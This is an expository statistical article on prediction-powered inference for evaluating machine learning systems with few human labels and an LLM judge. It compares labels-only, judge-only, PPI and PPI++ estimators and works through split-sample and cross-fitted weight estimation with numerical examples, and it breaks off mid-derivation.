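# Prediction-powered inference for evaluating machine learning systems with few human labels: split-sample and cross-fitted estimators and their mean-squared error

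## Estimating average performance from a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating an average when trusted measurements are scarce but predictions of them are plentiful. People who evaluate machine learning systems often want to know how well a system does by human standards, but can pay for only a few dozen human labels, while they can collect automatic labels for as many outputs as they like. PPI uses the human labels to correct the automatic ones. Whether the resulting estimate is more accurate than a plain average of the human labels depends on how many human labels there are and how well the automatic labels predict them.

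A team that has built an assistant for customer questions may want to know what share of its answers people would accept. It can't ask people about every answer, but it can easily ask a language model, which takes a question, an answer and a grading rubric and returns a verdict. Practitioners call this LLM-as-a-judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says automatic grading, often by a language model, is now "increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities". The guide also tells evaluators to check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

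In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), research assistants with little biology training took about four hours to grade all 48 long-form answers in a biology benchmark. A GPT-4.1 judge had similar accuracy and, by the study's rough estimate, required less than a thousandth of the time and money. Experts cost even more than research assistants, so human-labelled sets of a few dozen items are normal, at least in specialised fields.

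### The quantities involved

This section uses the notation of *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Y is the human label, the trusted score that a person gives to one output. In the simplest case, Y is 1 if the person accepts the output and 0 if not. The target, θ, is the average of Y over all the outputs the system would produce, so with yes-or-no labels θ is the acceptance rate. The same definitions work for other scores. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) also covers average precision and squared error, since each is an average of one number per item.

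θ is the average of the human graders' decisions, whether or not they are correct. Dev and colleagues caution that human graders make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that graders agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements, and treat the result as the truth. The methods below do the same, so θ includes any errors the graders share.

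F is the prediction, an automatic guess at Y for the same output. Here it is the judge's verdict, again 1 or 0. Some papers call F a pseudo-label. The team has n items with human labels and N without, and it runs the judge on all of them. N is usually far larger than n, often thousands compared with dozens.

Unless stated otherwise, we assume that the judge is fixed in advance, without tuning on the n labelled items, and that the team picks items for labelling at random from the whole collection. Teams can easily break the second assumption by choosing suspicious outputs, which are often the most worth a person's time but are a poor guide to the average output.

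An estimator is a rule that turns the data into a guess at θ, written θ̂. Had the team happened to draw different items, the same rule would have given a different guess, and the standard measures of quality describe what happens over many such draws. Bias is the average of θ̂ over the draws, minus θ. Variance is the average squared distance between θ̂ and its own average, and its square root is the standard error. Mean-squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between θ̂ and the target itself. Writing E for the average over draws,

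MSE = E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = bias² + variance.

This follows from writing the error θ̂ − θ as the deviation of θ̂ from its mean plus the bias, which is the difference between that mean and θ, and then squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations of θ̂ from its mean average to zero, which leaves the variance plus the squared bias. The MSE of an unbiased estimator therefore equals its variance. Squaring also gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 points counts as much as four errors of 5 points.

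Relative MSE, which is useful for comparing estimators, is an estimator's MSE divided by the MSE the team would get from its n human labels alone. A value below 1 means that the predictions helped.

### Using the human labels alone

The obvious estimator ignores the judge and averages the human labels:

θ̂ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n.

The papers call this the classical estimator, though "labels-only estimator" is more descriptive. It is unbiased because each randomly chosen label has mean θ. Its variance is σ_y²/n, where σ_y² is the variance of a single label. The sum of n independent labels has variance nσ_y², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n².

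For a yes-or-no label, σ_y² is θ(1 − θ). If people would accept 80% of the assistant's answers, then σ_y² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and with n = 40 the variance of the estimate is 0.16/40 = 0.004. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points, so an estimate of 74% or 86% would not be unusual.

A standard error of 6.3 points from 40 labels is too large for many of the decisions a team wants to make. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the true acceptance rate from 80% to 85%. If the team labels 40 answers from each version independently, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the team can't reliably detect the 5-point improvement. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, and reducing it from 6.3 points to 2 takes 400 labels instead of 40.

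Lee and colleagues point out that an average of 40 trusted labels is uncertain because another 40 answers could have contained a different number of good ones. This uncertainty would remain even if every label were beyond dispute.

### Using the judge alone

The judge scores far more items than humans label, and with N = 10,000 the sampling error of its average verdict is tiny. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes reporting raw judge scores, with no correction and no confidence interval, as common practice.

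The average verdict, however, is an estimate of how often the judge accepts an output, and the team asked how often people do. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the outputs that people would accept and 30% of the outputs that people would reject. Lee and colleagues use a judge with exactly these error rates, and it will serve as the running example from here on, together with a true acceptance rate of θ = 0.8. The judge's acceptance rate is then

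P(F = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

For a general θ, the same sum gives 0.3 + 0.6θ, which does not depend on N. The variance of the judge's average is σ_f²/N, where σ_f² is the variance of a single verdict, so more verdicts make the average more stable, but it converges to 0.78 rather than 0.80. With 10,000 verdicts, the standard error is 0.4 points and the bias is still 2 points.

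Two points is not much, and it would be unfair to the judge to hide this. With N very large its MSE is 0.02² = 0.0004, a tenth of the labels-only estimator's 0.004, and the team would need 400 human labels to do as well. But the small bias is luck. The judge wrongly rejects 8% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 6%, and the two errors nearly cancel. Change θ, keep the judge exactly as it is, and they stop cancelling:

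| True acceptance rate θ | Judge's average | Bias, in points | Root of MSE, judge alone | Root of MSE, 40 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 78% | −2 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 87% | −8 | 8.0 | 3.4 |

The judge overestimates systems whose true performance θ is below 75% and underestimates those above it. Fiedler states that the raw average is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. Strictly speaking, an imperfect judge can also give an unbiased average at one value of θ, as this one does at 75%, but a team can't tell whether its system is at that value without human labels.

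The table also shows that the judge understates differences in performance. When the true share of good outputs rises from 80% to 90%, the judge's average rises only from 78% to 84%. In general, the judge multiplies differences by q₁ + q₀ − 1, where q₁ is the share of good outputs it accepts and q₀ is the share of bad outputs it rejects. Here that factor is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6.

Shrinkage is sure to leave the better system ahead only if the judge makes the same errors on both systems, and Fiedler found cases where it does not. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. On the biology questions, the shrinkage factor was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge did barely better than guessing on Gemma's. On the mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies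 differed by 0.3 points, while their raw judge scores differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They took the users' votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. The judge's raw win rate differed noticeably from the users' for all six models they examined. In a separate simulation with the 90%-and-30% judge and 1,000 test items, confidence intervals around the raw average almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of θ. A larger N makes this worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

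*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that good agreement between a judge and people on a small sample does not justify using the judge's raw scores, though researchers often defend them this way. Standard significance tests on raw judge scores far too often gave significant results when there was no real difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement scores of about 0.80 to 0.90, conventionally labelled "almost perfect". With yes-or-no labels, better agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it.

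### How closely the judge follows people

So the judge's average is precise and wrong by an unknown amount, while the average of 40 human labels is right on average and imprecise. Any method that combines them needs a measure of how much a verdict reveals about the label on the same output. In the running example everything follows from how often each pair of outcomes occurs:

| | Judge accepts (F = 1) | Judge rejects (F = 0) | Total |
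|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts (Y = 1) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Person rejects (Y = 0) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For yes-or-no values the average product is the share of outputs that both the person and the judge accept, which is 0.72. If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with people's, that share would be 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624. The covariance is the excess:

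σ_fy = 0.72 − 0.624 = 0.096.

On its own 0.096 is hard to read, because covariance changes with the scale of the scores. Correlation, ρ, removes the scale by dividing by both standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The variances are σ_y² = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 and σ_f² = 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, so

ρ = σ_fy / (σ_f σ_y) = 0.096 / √(0.1716 × 0.16) ≈ 0.58.

The squared correlation, about 0.34 here, is the share of the variance in human labels that a linear prediction from the judge's verdict explains.

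The judge agrees with people on 86% of outputs (0.72 + 0.14), but its correlation with their labels is only 0.58 because much of that agreement arises from most outputs being good. Lee and colleagues mention the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything. In the running example, that judge would agree with people 80% of the time, but its covariance with their labels would be zero because a verdict that never changes gives no information about which outputs are good.

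A judge's bias is also separate from its correlation with human scores. If a judge scores every output exactly 10 points too high, its average is wrong by 10 points however many outputs it grades. But its correlation with the human scores is 1, and a single human label would be enough to find the offset. A biased judge can therefore be very useful to a team that has some human labels to compare with its scores.

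The table of joint outcomes also shows how much bias hand-picking items for labelling can cause. If the team sent human labellers only the outputs that the judge had rejected, the labellers would accept 0.08/0.22, or about 36%, of them. Each of forty such labels would be trustworthy, but their average would underestimate the system's acceptance rate by about 44 percentage points.

The running example treats N as effectively infinite, as Mani and colleagues do for most of their analysis, so the team knows the judge's average, μ_f = 0.78, and the variance of its verdicts, σ_f² = 0.1716, without error. It does not know the covariance, σ_fy. Mani and colleagues stress that the covariance can be estimated only from items that have both a verdict and a human label, so however large the pool, the team must estimate it from the same few labels it uses to estimate θ. With 40 labels, the usual estimate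 of σ_fy has a standard error of about 0.036, compared with a true value of 0.096.

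## Correcting the judge's average and weighting its predictions

The judge grades the 40 human-labelled items as well as the pool, so the team can use the difference between its grades and people's on those items to correct its average on the pool. Suppose people accept 30 of the 40 answers and the judge accepts 29. The judge's acceptance rate is 2.5 points lower than people's, so the team adds 2.5 points to its average on the pool. If that average is 78%, the corrected estimate is 80.5%.

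This is the original form of PPI. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for scientists who have a good predictive model and expensive measurements, and tried it on data from fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology. Write f̄_N for the judge's average on the pool, and ȳ and f̄_n for the average human label and the average verdict on the labelled items. Then

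θ̂_PPI = f̄_N + (ȳ − f̄_n).

### Unbiased with any judge

Over many draws, f̄_N and f̄_n both average μ_f, the judge's acceptance rate over all outputs, and ȳ averages θ. So

E[θ̂_PPI] = μ_f + θ − μ_f = θ.

The judge's rate cancels in expectation, whatever it is, so PPI would still be unbiased if the team replaced the judge with a coin toss, though the estimate would be noisier.

The proof relies on f̄_N and f̄_n having the same mean. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists two conditions for this. The labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, and the predictor must come from separate data. Hand-picking the items to label breaks the first condition. For example, if the only labelled outputs are ones the judge rejected, and people accept about 36% of those, PPI gives an impossible acceptance rate of 0.78 + 0.36 − 0 = 1.14,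 or 114%.

A team comparing two systems also needs to estimate a separate correction for each, rather than one from both systems' labels together. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that a shared correction cancels out of the difference between two groups, which leaves a bias equal to the difference in the judge's average error between them. The judge in the running example shrinks a 10-point gap to 6 points, so with a shared correction the team's estimate would average 6 points, however many labels it had.

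### The variance of PPI

If the pool is separate from the labelled items, f̄_N is independent of ȳ − f̄_n and their variances add:

Var(θ̂_PPI) = Var(Y − F)/n + σ_f²/N.

The second term is tiny for a large pool. With N = 10,000, it is 0.1716/10,000, or about 0.00002. The first term is the variance of the human-minus-judge difference divided by n, which is small, so nearly all the remaining error comes from estimating the correction.

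In the running example, Y − F is 1 for the 8% of outputs that the judge wrongly rejects, −1 for the 6% that it wrongly accepts, and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.02 and its mean square is 0.14, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.1396. The variance of a human label is 0.16, so with a large pool PPI has a relative MSE of 0.1396/0.16 ≈ 0.87. With 40 labels, the 10,000 judge verdicts reduce the standard error only from 6.3 points to 5.9.

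It could easily have been worse. Expanding the variance of the difference gives

Var(Y − F) = σ_y² + σ_f² − 2σ_fy.

Subtracting the verdict from the label removes some of the variation that the two share, but it also brings in the judge's own variation. With a large pool, PPI beats the labels-only estimator exactly when σ_f² < 2σ_fy. Dividing both sides by 2σ_fσ_y turns this into a condition on the correlation:

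ρ > σ_f / (2σ_y).

Song and colleagues derive the covariance form of the same condition. For a smaller pool, the right-hand side is multiplied by 1 + n/N.

If the judge accepts outputs about as often as people do, σ_f and σ_y are about equal, and the correlation has to exceed about 0.5 for PPI to help. In the running example, the judge agrees with people on 86% of outputs and the correlation is 0.58. The threshold is 0.414/(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.52, so PPI only just helps.

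### Choosing how much to trust the judge

PPI is easier to diagnose after a small rearrangement:

θ̂_PPI = ȳ + (f̄_N − f̄_n).

The PPI estimate now starts from the human average and adjusts it for an unlucky draw of labelled answers. In the example at the start of this section, the judge accepted 72.5% of the labelled answers and 78% of the pool, which suggests that the 40 labelled answers were a little worse than the pool as a whole. PPI therefore raises the human average by the full 5.5 points, from 75% to 80.5%.

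Adding the full 5.5 points would be too much. People accept 0.72/0.78, or about 92%, of the outputs that the judge accepts, and 0.08/0.22, or about 36%, of those that it rejects, a gap of 56 points. So if the judge's acceptance rate is 5.5 points higher in the pool than in the labelled sample, people's acceptance rate should be about 0.56 × 5.5 ≈ 3.1 points higher. Adding 3.1 points to 75% gives 78.1%.

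The general version multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

θ̂_λ = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n).

A weight of 0 gives the labels-only estimator and a weight of 1 gives PPI. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced the weight in *PPI++* because the original method can do worse than the labels alone. They call the choice of weight "power tuning", and the PPI++ method estimates the best weight from the data. The rest of this section mostly assumes that the team already knows the best weight.

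For any weight fixed in advance the estimator is unbiased, because f̄_N − f̄_n averages zero and multiplying zero by λ changes nothing. Only the variance depends on λ. The labelled items contribute the variance of Y − λF divided by n, and the pool contributes λ²σ_f²/N. Together these make

Var(θ̂_λ) = (1/n) [σ_y² − 2λσ_fy + λ²(1 + n/N)σ_f²].

This is a parabola in λ. Its slope, −2σ_fy + 2λ(1 + n/N)σ_f², divided by n, is zero at

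λ* = σ_fy / ((1 + n/N)σ_f²).

Putting λ* back into the variance gives

Var(θ̂_λ*) = (σ_y²/n) (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

When the best weight λ* is known, using the judge's predictions can't raise the variance, and it lowers the variance whenever the predictions are correlated with the human labels. If they are uncorrelated, λ* is 0 and the predictions drop out of the estimator.

In the running example with a large pool, λ* = 0.096/0.1716 ≈ 0.56, which matches the 56-point gap above. They match because σ_fy/σ_f² is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the human label from the verdict, and with a yes-or-no judge that slope is the difference between the two acceptance rates. At this weight, the relative MSE is 1 − 0.34 ≈ 0.66, compared with 0.87 at λ = 1, and the standard error with 40 labels is 5.2 points.

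The table repeats the calculation for other systems, with the same judge error rates and a large pool:

| True acceptance rate θ | Correlation ρ | Relative MSE of PPI (λ = 1) | Best weight λ* | Relative MSE at λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
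| 95% | 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

When 90% of outputs are good, PPI without a weight is worse than ignoring the judge, and at 95% it more than doubles the MSE. At 95%, the 10% of good outputs that the judge wrongly rejects make up nearly three quarters of its rejections, so most of the variation in its verdicts is noise. The best weight is therefore smaller. Even with that weight, the gain at 95% is only 15%, so the same judge helps less when the system being evaluated is very good.

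The parabola also shows what a wrong weight costs. Completing the square gives

relative MSE at λ = relative MSE at λ* + (λ − λ*)² (1 + n/N) σ_f²/σ_y².

In the running example, a weight that is off from the best one by 0.1 adds only about 0.01 to the relative MSE, while PPI's weight, which is off by 0.44, adds 0.21. The MSE curve is symmetric around λ*, so when λ* is positive, every weight between 0 and 2λ* gives a lower MSE than the labels alone. PPI uses a weight of 1, so it helps exactly when λ* is above one half, which is equivalent to the earlier condition on the correlation.

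For yes-or-no verdicts and labels, the best weight lies between −1 and 1. For ratings it can be larger. If people use the whole of a ten-point scale and the judge's scores move half a point for every point of theirs, a weight of 2 stretches the judge's scores to match. A judge that tends to prefer what people dislike has a negative best weight, which reverses its scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in the PPI++ paper that any real weight works for estimating a mean, but they keep the weight between 0 and 1 for some harder problems, such as logistic regression.

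### How large the pool has to be

The size of the pool matters only through the factor 1 + n/N. With 40 labels and 10,000 unlabelled items, the factor is 1.004, which the team can ignore, and the relative MSE at the best weight is 0.66. With 200 unlabelled items the factor is 1.2 and the relative MSE is 0.72. With only 40 they are 2 and 0.83. A pool five times the size of the labelled set therefore gives most of the benefit, and about a thousand verdicts give nearly all of it. Further verdicts add little, so the team's money is better spent on improving the judge or collecting more human labels.

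Some versions of PPI average the verdicts over all n + N items, including the labelled ones. This pulls the overall average towards that of the labelled items, which shrinks the adjustment to 1/(1 + n/N) of its size. The PPI++ paper points out that a standard missing-data estimator is therefore the weighted estimator with λ = 1/(1 + n/N). Both versions give the same estimate when each uses its best weight.

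### What the correlation is worth in labels

A relative MSE of 0.66 is hard to put into a budget. Boyeau and colleagues convert it into an effective sample size, the number of human labels that the labels-only estimator would need for the same precision. Since that estimator's variance is σ_y² divided by the number of labels, the effective sample size at the best weight is

n / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)), or about n / (1 − ρ²) for a large pool.

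In the running example, combining 40 human labels with the judge's predictions gives an estimate about as accurate as one from 60 human labels alone. If the system's true rate is 95%, the equivalent number is only 47.

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so weak judges help very little. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to having 10% more labels, and a correlation of 0.5 to having a third more. Doubling the effective sample size takes a correlation of about 0.71, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by more than five. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calls this multiplier the sample efficiency factor and proves that, for yes-or-no scores, it can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the system it grades.

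A team planning a study can calculate how many human labels it needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of labels that would be enough without a judge. The team needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human labels, however large the pool. For n* = 100 and a squared correlation of 0.1, doubling the total items from 200 to 400 lowers the requirement only from 95 labels to 92. With a squared correlation of 0.8, the same doubling lowers it from 33 to 25.

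These savings depend on a correlation that the team has to guess or estimate in a pilot. In another of Kim's examples, n* is 200, the judge scores 2,000 items and the squared correlation is 0.7, so 65 human labels are enough. If the true squared correlation is 0.5, the team needs 105 by the same formula. A team that collected only 65 because it trusted an optimistic pilot would get a much less precise estimate than it had planned.

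Arawjo simulated how many labels a judge saves in statistical tests, using pools of 1,000 items of which people label between 15 and 200. When the squared correlation was below about 0.2, adding the judge was equivalent to having less than 1.25 times as many human labels, for every type of score. At about 0.4, the multiple exceeded 1.25 for every type, and Arawjo recommends aiming for this level. The large-pool formula gives 1.67 at that level, so it is better to treat the formula as showing what a team could get under good conditions. The judge in the running example has a squared correlation of 0.34, just below the level Arawjo recommends.

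In the earlier comparison between versions of the assistant at 80% and 85%, using the judge with the best weight for each version reduces the standard error of the difference only from 8.5 points to about 7.0, which is still too large to detect the improvement reliably. Reducing the standard error for a single system to 2 points takes about 266 human labels with the judge, instead of 400 without it.

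### Older versions of the same estimator

Survey statisticians faced this problem decades earlier. A statistical office may have register data on everyone in a country but can interview only a few thousand people. It can predict each person's answer from the register, average the predictions, and use the interviews to correct the average. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) credits this "difference estimator" to Cassel and colleagues in 1976 and writes it for totals, as the sum of the predictions over the whole population plus a weighted sum of the prediction errors in the sample. When everyone is equally likely to be in the sample, dividing by the population size gives PPI. The survey estimator is likewise unbiased however poor the predictions are. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation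 in survey sampling* (2026) traces the wider approach to Cochran's work on regression estimators in 1942.

Mozer compares the formulas and finds that PPI is the difference estimator and PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. The second match is slightly looser because the survey version estimates its slope from the labelled sample alone, while PPI++ also uses the pool to estimate the variance of the predictions and includes the factor 1 + n/N. With a large pool, both slopes estimate the same number.

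Survey statisticians also usually estimate a different quantity, the average over a fixed population such as the residents of one country. The average prediction over that population is a known constant. An evaluation team is in the same position if it cares only about last month's 10,000 answers, or about the questions in one benchmark. The pool then contributes no sampling error, and the variance of PPI is (1 − n/N) times the variance of the human-minus-judge differences, divided by n, where N now counts the whole set. The factor 1 − n/N barely changes the variance for 40 labels out of 10,000, but cuts it by a fifth for 200 labels out of 1,000.

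Mozer complains that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged these roots. This is a little unfair to the original paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. The complaint fits the PPI++ paper better, which describes survey methods as limited to simple quantities and as not using machine learning, although survey statisticians had already published versions with regression trees and random forests. The estimator is not new for average scores, which are what most evaluations report, but PPI added a treatment of medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients with an arbitrary black-box predictor.

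It is also a control variate, a standard device in computer simulation. An analyst simulating a queue to estimate the average waiting time can also record the service times, whose true average is known because it is an input to the program. If the simulated customers happened to need longer service than that average, their waits were probably too long as well, so the analyst lowers the estimate. The service time corresponds to the judge's verdict, and its known average corresponds to f̄_N with an infinite pool. The best multiplier is again a covariance divided by a variance.

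Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied control variates to the evaluation of language systems five years before PPI. Instead of a language model, they used older automatic metrics such as ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by how much wording it shares with a reference answer. They rescaled the metric to have mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied it by its covariance with the human scores, and subtracted the result from each human score before averaging. The resulting average is the weighted estimator above for an infinite pool. Mani and colleagues call the method largely identical to PPI++ for estimating a mean.

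The 2018 paper also proved that no unbiased estimator using the same human scores and the same metric has a lower worst-case variance, given the variances and the covariance. A better formula was therefore unlikely to help much. On about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers, the estimator saved only 7–13% of the cost. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human judgements of single answers was only 0.31, and 0.31² is about 0.10.

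Noisy human labels were as much of a problem as poor metrics. Chaganty and colleagues split the variance of a label into real differences between outputs and disagreement between annotators about the same output. For several of their questions to annotators, the two parts were about equal. Even a metric that perfectly matched average human opinion would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with a single person's label, and it could at most halve the number of labels needed. Asking annotators a better question can raise this limit, which improving the judge can't do. When annotators edited a summary to fix its faults instead of rating it on a scale, the disagreement variance fell to about a third. Teams that now work on prompting the judge might do as well by rewriting the annotators' instructions.

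### The claim that PPI++ always improves

The discussion so far assumes that the team knows the best weight, but in practice the team has to estimate it from data. In the abstract of the PPI++ paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues say their confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", whatever the quality of the predictions. Later in the paper, they qualify this claim, saying that PPI++ dominates the labels-only method "asymptotically", meaning in the limit as the number of labels grows. Boyeau and colleagues add the same qualification.

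The PPI++ paper supports the claim with simulations in which the human score follows a standard normal distribution and the prediction is that score plus noise. The pool has 10,000 items, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. Under the formulas above, the best weight at a noise level of 0.1 is 0.99, so PPI++ should match PPI. At a noise level of 1, the best weight is one half, and PPI should have the same variance as the labels-only method, while PPI++ should have half that variance. At a noise level of 2, PPI should have four times the labels-only variance, while PPI++, with a best weight of 0.2, should have 20% less variance than labels-only. The simulated interval widths followed this pattern, and the paper describes PPI++ as "essentially never worse" than either alternative.

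The proof rests on how quickly the error from estimating the weight dies out. Write λ̂ for the estimated weight. Using it in place of λ* changes the estimate by

(λ̂ − λ*)(f̄_N − f̄_n).

Each factor shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so their product, the extra error, shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the main error of the estimate shrinks only as 1/√n. With a hundred times as many labels, the main error falls to a tenth of its size and the extra error to a hundredth. As n grows, the extra error becomes negligible relative to the main error, and in the limit PPI++ does as well as if the team had known λ*.

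Forty labels are not close to that limit. In the running example, the covariance has a standard error of 0.036, which gives the weight a standard error of about 0.21. The best weight is 0.56, so a team could easily end up using 0.35 or 0.77. With this judge, an error of that size does little harm, since a fixed weight that was off by 0.21 would raise the relative MSE from 0.66 to 0.71. With a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to people's, the best weight is 0, and any other weight makes the estimate worse than using the labels alone. Mani and colleagues quote the "always improve" claim and object that the guarantee applies when labels are plentiful, whereas PPI++ is most valuable when they are scarce.

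## Three ways to estimate the weight from the labels

With a large pool, the best weight for the judge is λ* = σ_fy/σ_f², and the team has to estimate the covariance σ_fy from its few human labels. The team also uses these labels to calculate the average human score. Three versions of PPI++ differ in whether they allow a label to be used for both purposes at once.

All three use the ordinary sample covariance,

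σ̂_fy = [(y₁ − ȳ)(f₁ − f̄) + … + (yₙ − ȳ)(fₙ − f̄)] / (n − 1),

which equals σ_fy on average for any n above 1. They also take the judge's mean μ_f and variance σ_f² as known from the pool.

### The procedures

The single-sample estimator uses every label for both jobs:

1. Calculate ȳ, f̄ and σ̂_fy from all n labelled items.
2. Set the weight to λ̂ = σ̂_fy/σ_f².
3. Report θ̂_single = ȳ + λ̂(μ_f − f̄).

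This is PPI++ as Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed it. Chaganty and colleagues proposed an earlier version that divides the covariance by n instead of n − 1.

The split-sample estimator gives each label one job:

1. Divide the labelled items at random into two folds, A and B, with m = n/2 items each.
2. Calculate the covariance on fold A alone and set λ̂_A = σ̂_fy,A/σ_f².
3. Calculate the averages on fold B alone and report θ̂_split = ȳ_B + λ̂_A(μ_f − f̄_B).

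The cross-fitted estimator gives each label both jobs, but never in the same calculation:

1. Calculate the split-sample estimate with the weight from A and the averages from B.
2. Swap the folds and calculate it again, with the weight from B and the averages from A.
3. Report the average of the two, which simplifies to θ̂_cross = ȳ + ½[λ̂_A(μ_f − f̄_B) + λ̂_B(μ_f − f̄_A)].

The judge stays the same across folds, and only the weight changes. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) instead trains the predictor fold by fold.

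The formulas in the paper by Mani and colleagues differ between versions. The first version, from May 2025, defines the split-sample estimator separately and uses n for the size of one fold. The ICML 2026 version treats that estimator as one half of the cross-fitted estimator and uses n for the total across folds.

### Eight items by hand

Suppose the team has only eight labelled answers and knows from the pool that μ_f = 0.78 and σ_f² = 0.1716, as in the running example.

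| Item | Fold | Person (Y) | Judge (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 1 |

For yes-or-no values there is a shortcut to the sample covariance. Take the number of items that both the person and the judge accept, subtract nȳf̄, and divide by n − 1. For all eight items this is (6 − 8 × 0.875 × 0.75)/7 ≈ 0.107. The same calculation on each fold gives the other rows:

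| Items | ȳ | f̄ | σ̂_fy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.107 | 0.62 |
| Fold A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.97 |
| Fold B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The single-sample estimate is 0.875 + 0.62 × (0.78 − 0.75) ≈ 0.894, or 89.4%. The split-sample estimate is 1 + 0.97 × (0.78 − 1) ≈ 0.786. With the folds swapped it is 0.75 + 0 × (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.75, so the cross-fitted estimate is 76.8%. The plain average of the labels is 87.5%.

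The judge's estimated weight in fold B is zero, even though people and the judge agree on every item, because neither set of answers varies and their covariance is therefore zero. This lack of variation is common in very small folds. In the running example, people, the judge or both give the same answer to every item in just over half of all folds of four, and in fewer than 2% of folds of 20.

The split-sample estimate is the closest of these to the running example's true rate of 80%, but only by luck. If items 4 and 5 had swapped folds, the cross-fitted estimate would have been 89.7%, and one of the two estimates behind it would have been an impossible 104.4%. Of all the ways to divide these eight items into two folds of four, three in seven give 76.8% and four in seven give 89.7%, even though the labels are the same. A team that uses two folds should therefore fix the division before it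 sees any results, so that it can't pick the division that gives the estimate it prefers.

### The bias from using labels twice

The average label ȳ is unbiased, so any bias in the single-sample estimator comes from the adjustment:

bias = E[λ̂(μ_f − f̄)].

With a fixed weight this would be zero, because f̄ equals μ_f on average. But λ̂ and f̄ are computed from the same items and tend to be correlated.

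With 50 labelled items in the running example, the judge accepts 39 on average. In samples where it accepts only 35, its verdicts vary more than usual, so the sample covariance tends to be large and the weight averages 0.70. In samples where it accepts 43, the verdicts vary less and the weight averages 0.40. Both acceptance rates are 8 percentage points from the average, so the first kind of sample raises the estimate by 0.70 × 8 = 5.6 points on average, and the second lowers it by only 0.40 × 8 = 3.2. With the best weight of 0.56, both adjustments would be about 4.5 points and would cancel. The estimated weight makes upward adjustments too large and downward ones too small, so the estimate is too high on average.

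The exact size takes a few lines of algebra. Write u = Y − θ and v = F − μ_f for the deviations from the true means, so that both average zero. The sample covariance is then

σ̂_fy = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ − nūv̄) / (n − 1).

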